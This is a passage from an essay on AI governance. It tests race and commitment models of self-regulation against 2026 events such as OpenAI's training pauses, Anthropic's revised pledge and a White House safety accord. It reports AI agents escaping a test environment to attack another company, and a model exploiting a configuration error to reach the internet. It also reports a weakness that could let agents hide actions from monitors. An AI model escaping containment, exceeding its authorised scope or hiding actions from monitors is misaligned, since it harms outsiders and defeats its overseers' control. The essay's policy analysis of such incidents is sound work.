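In single-round games, GPT-4o's behaviour matched the theory when enforcement was cheap, and Mistral Large's matched it when enforcement was expensive. The theory is about how behaviour changes with the cost of enforcement, but neither model's behaviour changed much with it.

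The two models also differed when the same three players played ten rounds without conditional trust. GPT-4o's developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperated less at first and more later. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models may have absorbed public distrust of regulators from their training data. The study is better evidence about how two older models respond to a description of regulation than about how regulation works. It is also a reason for governments to be careful about asking a language model which regulatory regime to choose, since a different model might recommend the opposite.

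### What failure costs a company

Unlike players in an experiment, companies make choices that have real consequences, including for outsiders. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this the first confirmed instance of a leading AI developer losing control of one of its own models during a formal test.

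OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models under supervision.

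In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown ways to reach the internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

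These decisions are relevant to the race model's assumption that failure harms the developer. The July attack harmed another company first, yet OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs. It may have feared lawsuits, lost customers or a worse accident inside its systems. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, so even a company that didn't care about the public would have a reason not to sell it.

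OpenAI stopped work and postponed a product without an official order, and supporters of self-regulation can argue that its own engineers knew best what to repair. But the first pause came only after agents had attacked an outside company, and the stricter controls that followed did not prevent the September incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

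The pauses were also short, lasting 25 days in total, not counting the hold on the largest run. That is less than 5% of the 18-month race in Gan's illustrative model, where a common rule that made a large difference to safety extended the race by at least a year. OpenAI's conduct therefore supports the view that private losses can make a company stop and fix a known fault, but it is much weaker evidence that such losses can make a company go slowly enough before anything has gone wrong.

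### Promises without a penalty

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had written the pledge itself, so it could change the terms instead of breaking them. The commitment model leaves out this possibility. Critics of self-regulation can fairly argue that a company is most likely to rewrite a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when the public most needs the promise kept.

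The change can also be read more favourably. An unconditional pledge resembles the independent safe developer in that model, who loses the race to any unsafe rival. The pledgers who succeed in the model act safely only with partners who make the same promise. Anthropic's new position is conditional too, but on its lead rather than on a rival's promise. Two companies that are level could both follow such a policy and never pause. A condition based on what competitors agree to do would be closer to the arrangement that works in the model.

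The White House accord of September 2026 involves several competitors. It has four layers of internal and outside checks, which cover dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical or biological threats. The six signatories also agreed to keep their models from gaining unintended access to other systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies will meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open whether its terms should one day become law.

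In the commitment model, a false promise leaves a company better off than an open refusal if there is no sanction for breaking it. Trump called the accord morally binding. Without a sanction, the remaining penalty for breaking it is damage to a company's reputation, which deters companies only if outsiders can recognise a breach.

Some breaches became easier to recognise in December. After officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal oversight team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and aim to hold the first board committee review, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Journalists can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it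 much harder to learn what the auditor discovers, because the auditor reports to the company's own board committee.

The accord could still be useful as a trial. Companies can develop common tests before a legislature makes them compulsory, and critics can hold them to a published date. But the companies set the standards themselves and can leave without a fine. The leaders of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the White House event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. If either company trains its own frontier models, it will not have even a moral obligation under the accord.

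### Who will slow down first?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that described pressure from rivals much as the race model does. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow down together do not yet exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not call for a pause. The signatories disagreed about the details. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, preferred to let companies design the mechanisms voluntarily first, while Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

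On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of frontier models whenever safeguards could not keep up. He had seen little sense in such proposals in 2023, when models were less capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had set aside their rivalry within nine hours.

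In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms' expectations of each other decide whether they race or slow down together at intermediate levels of danger. Public statements could therefore help even without a penalty, if they changed those expectations. Altman also accepted Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Outsiders could then see whether a company had really slowed down, which matters because a joint slowdown in the model depends on firms noticing quickly when a rival speeds up.

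However, a company gives up very little by endorsing a slower race, and it gains if its rivals then slow down, whether or not it does so itself. The employees' request for government help also counts against relying on companies alone, since they would have had little need for it if they expected their employers to coordinate on their own.

The race models leave out American competition law, which makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. In September, a lawsuit in California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of making such an agreement, and claimed that it would give customers less for their subscriptions. Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports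 that the complaint cites the July statement and the exchange on 12 September.

A lawsuit does not show whether the companies had an agreement, but the threat of being sued changes their incentives. In the commitment model, an institution punishes companies that break a safety agreement, but in this case a court might punish them for making one. A government that wanted self-regulation to work might therefore have to pass a law that permits such agreements.

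### Why these cases cannot establish cause

Too much changed at once to tell which assumption explains what the companies did. OpenAI's August pause followed both the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyber-attacks. Either could have prompted the pause on its own. No comparable company had the same accident without facing legal, commercial and political consequences, so nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without them.

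Outsiders also cannot observe the central quantities. A supporter of the race model can explain a pause by saying that the company believed p_r was high, and a decision to carry on by saying that it believed p_r was low. Without a separate measurement of what the company believed, neither decision tests the model.

These companies were also not operating under laissez-faire, since California's act and ordinary injury law already applied to them and Congress was considering further rules. A voluntary pause may be an attempt to avoid stricter rules. If so, the prospect of regulation led to the pause, and companies might not pause without that prospect.

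The public record is selective as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. A company that monitors its models carefully will find more of these incidents, and one that discloses them will look more dangerous than a competitor that does not. The companies also respond to each other's accidents and announcements, so if four company leaders endorse the same proposal on the same day, their endorsements are not independent evidence.

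One advantage of using the accord's deadlines as a test is that the White House announced them before anyone knew whether the companies would meet them. A missed deadline would be clear evidence that an unenforced promise was not enough for that company. If all six companies meet the deadlines, the result will be harder to interpret, because a company would hire an auditor by 31 December whether it took its promise seriously or only wanted to discourage Congress from passing a law.
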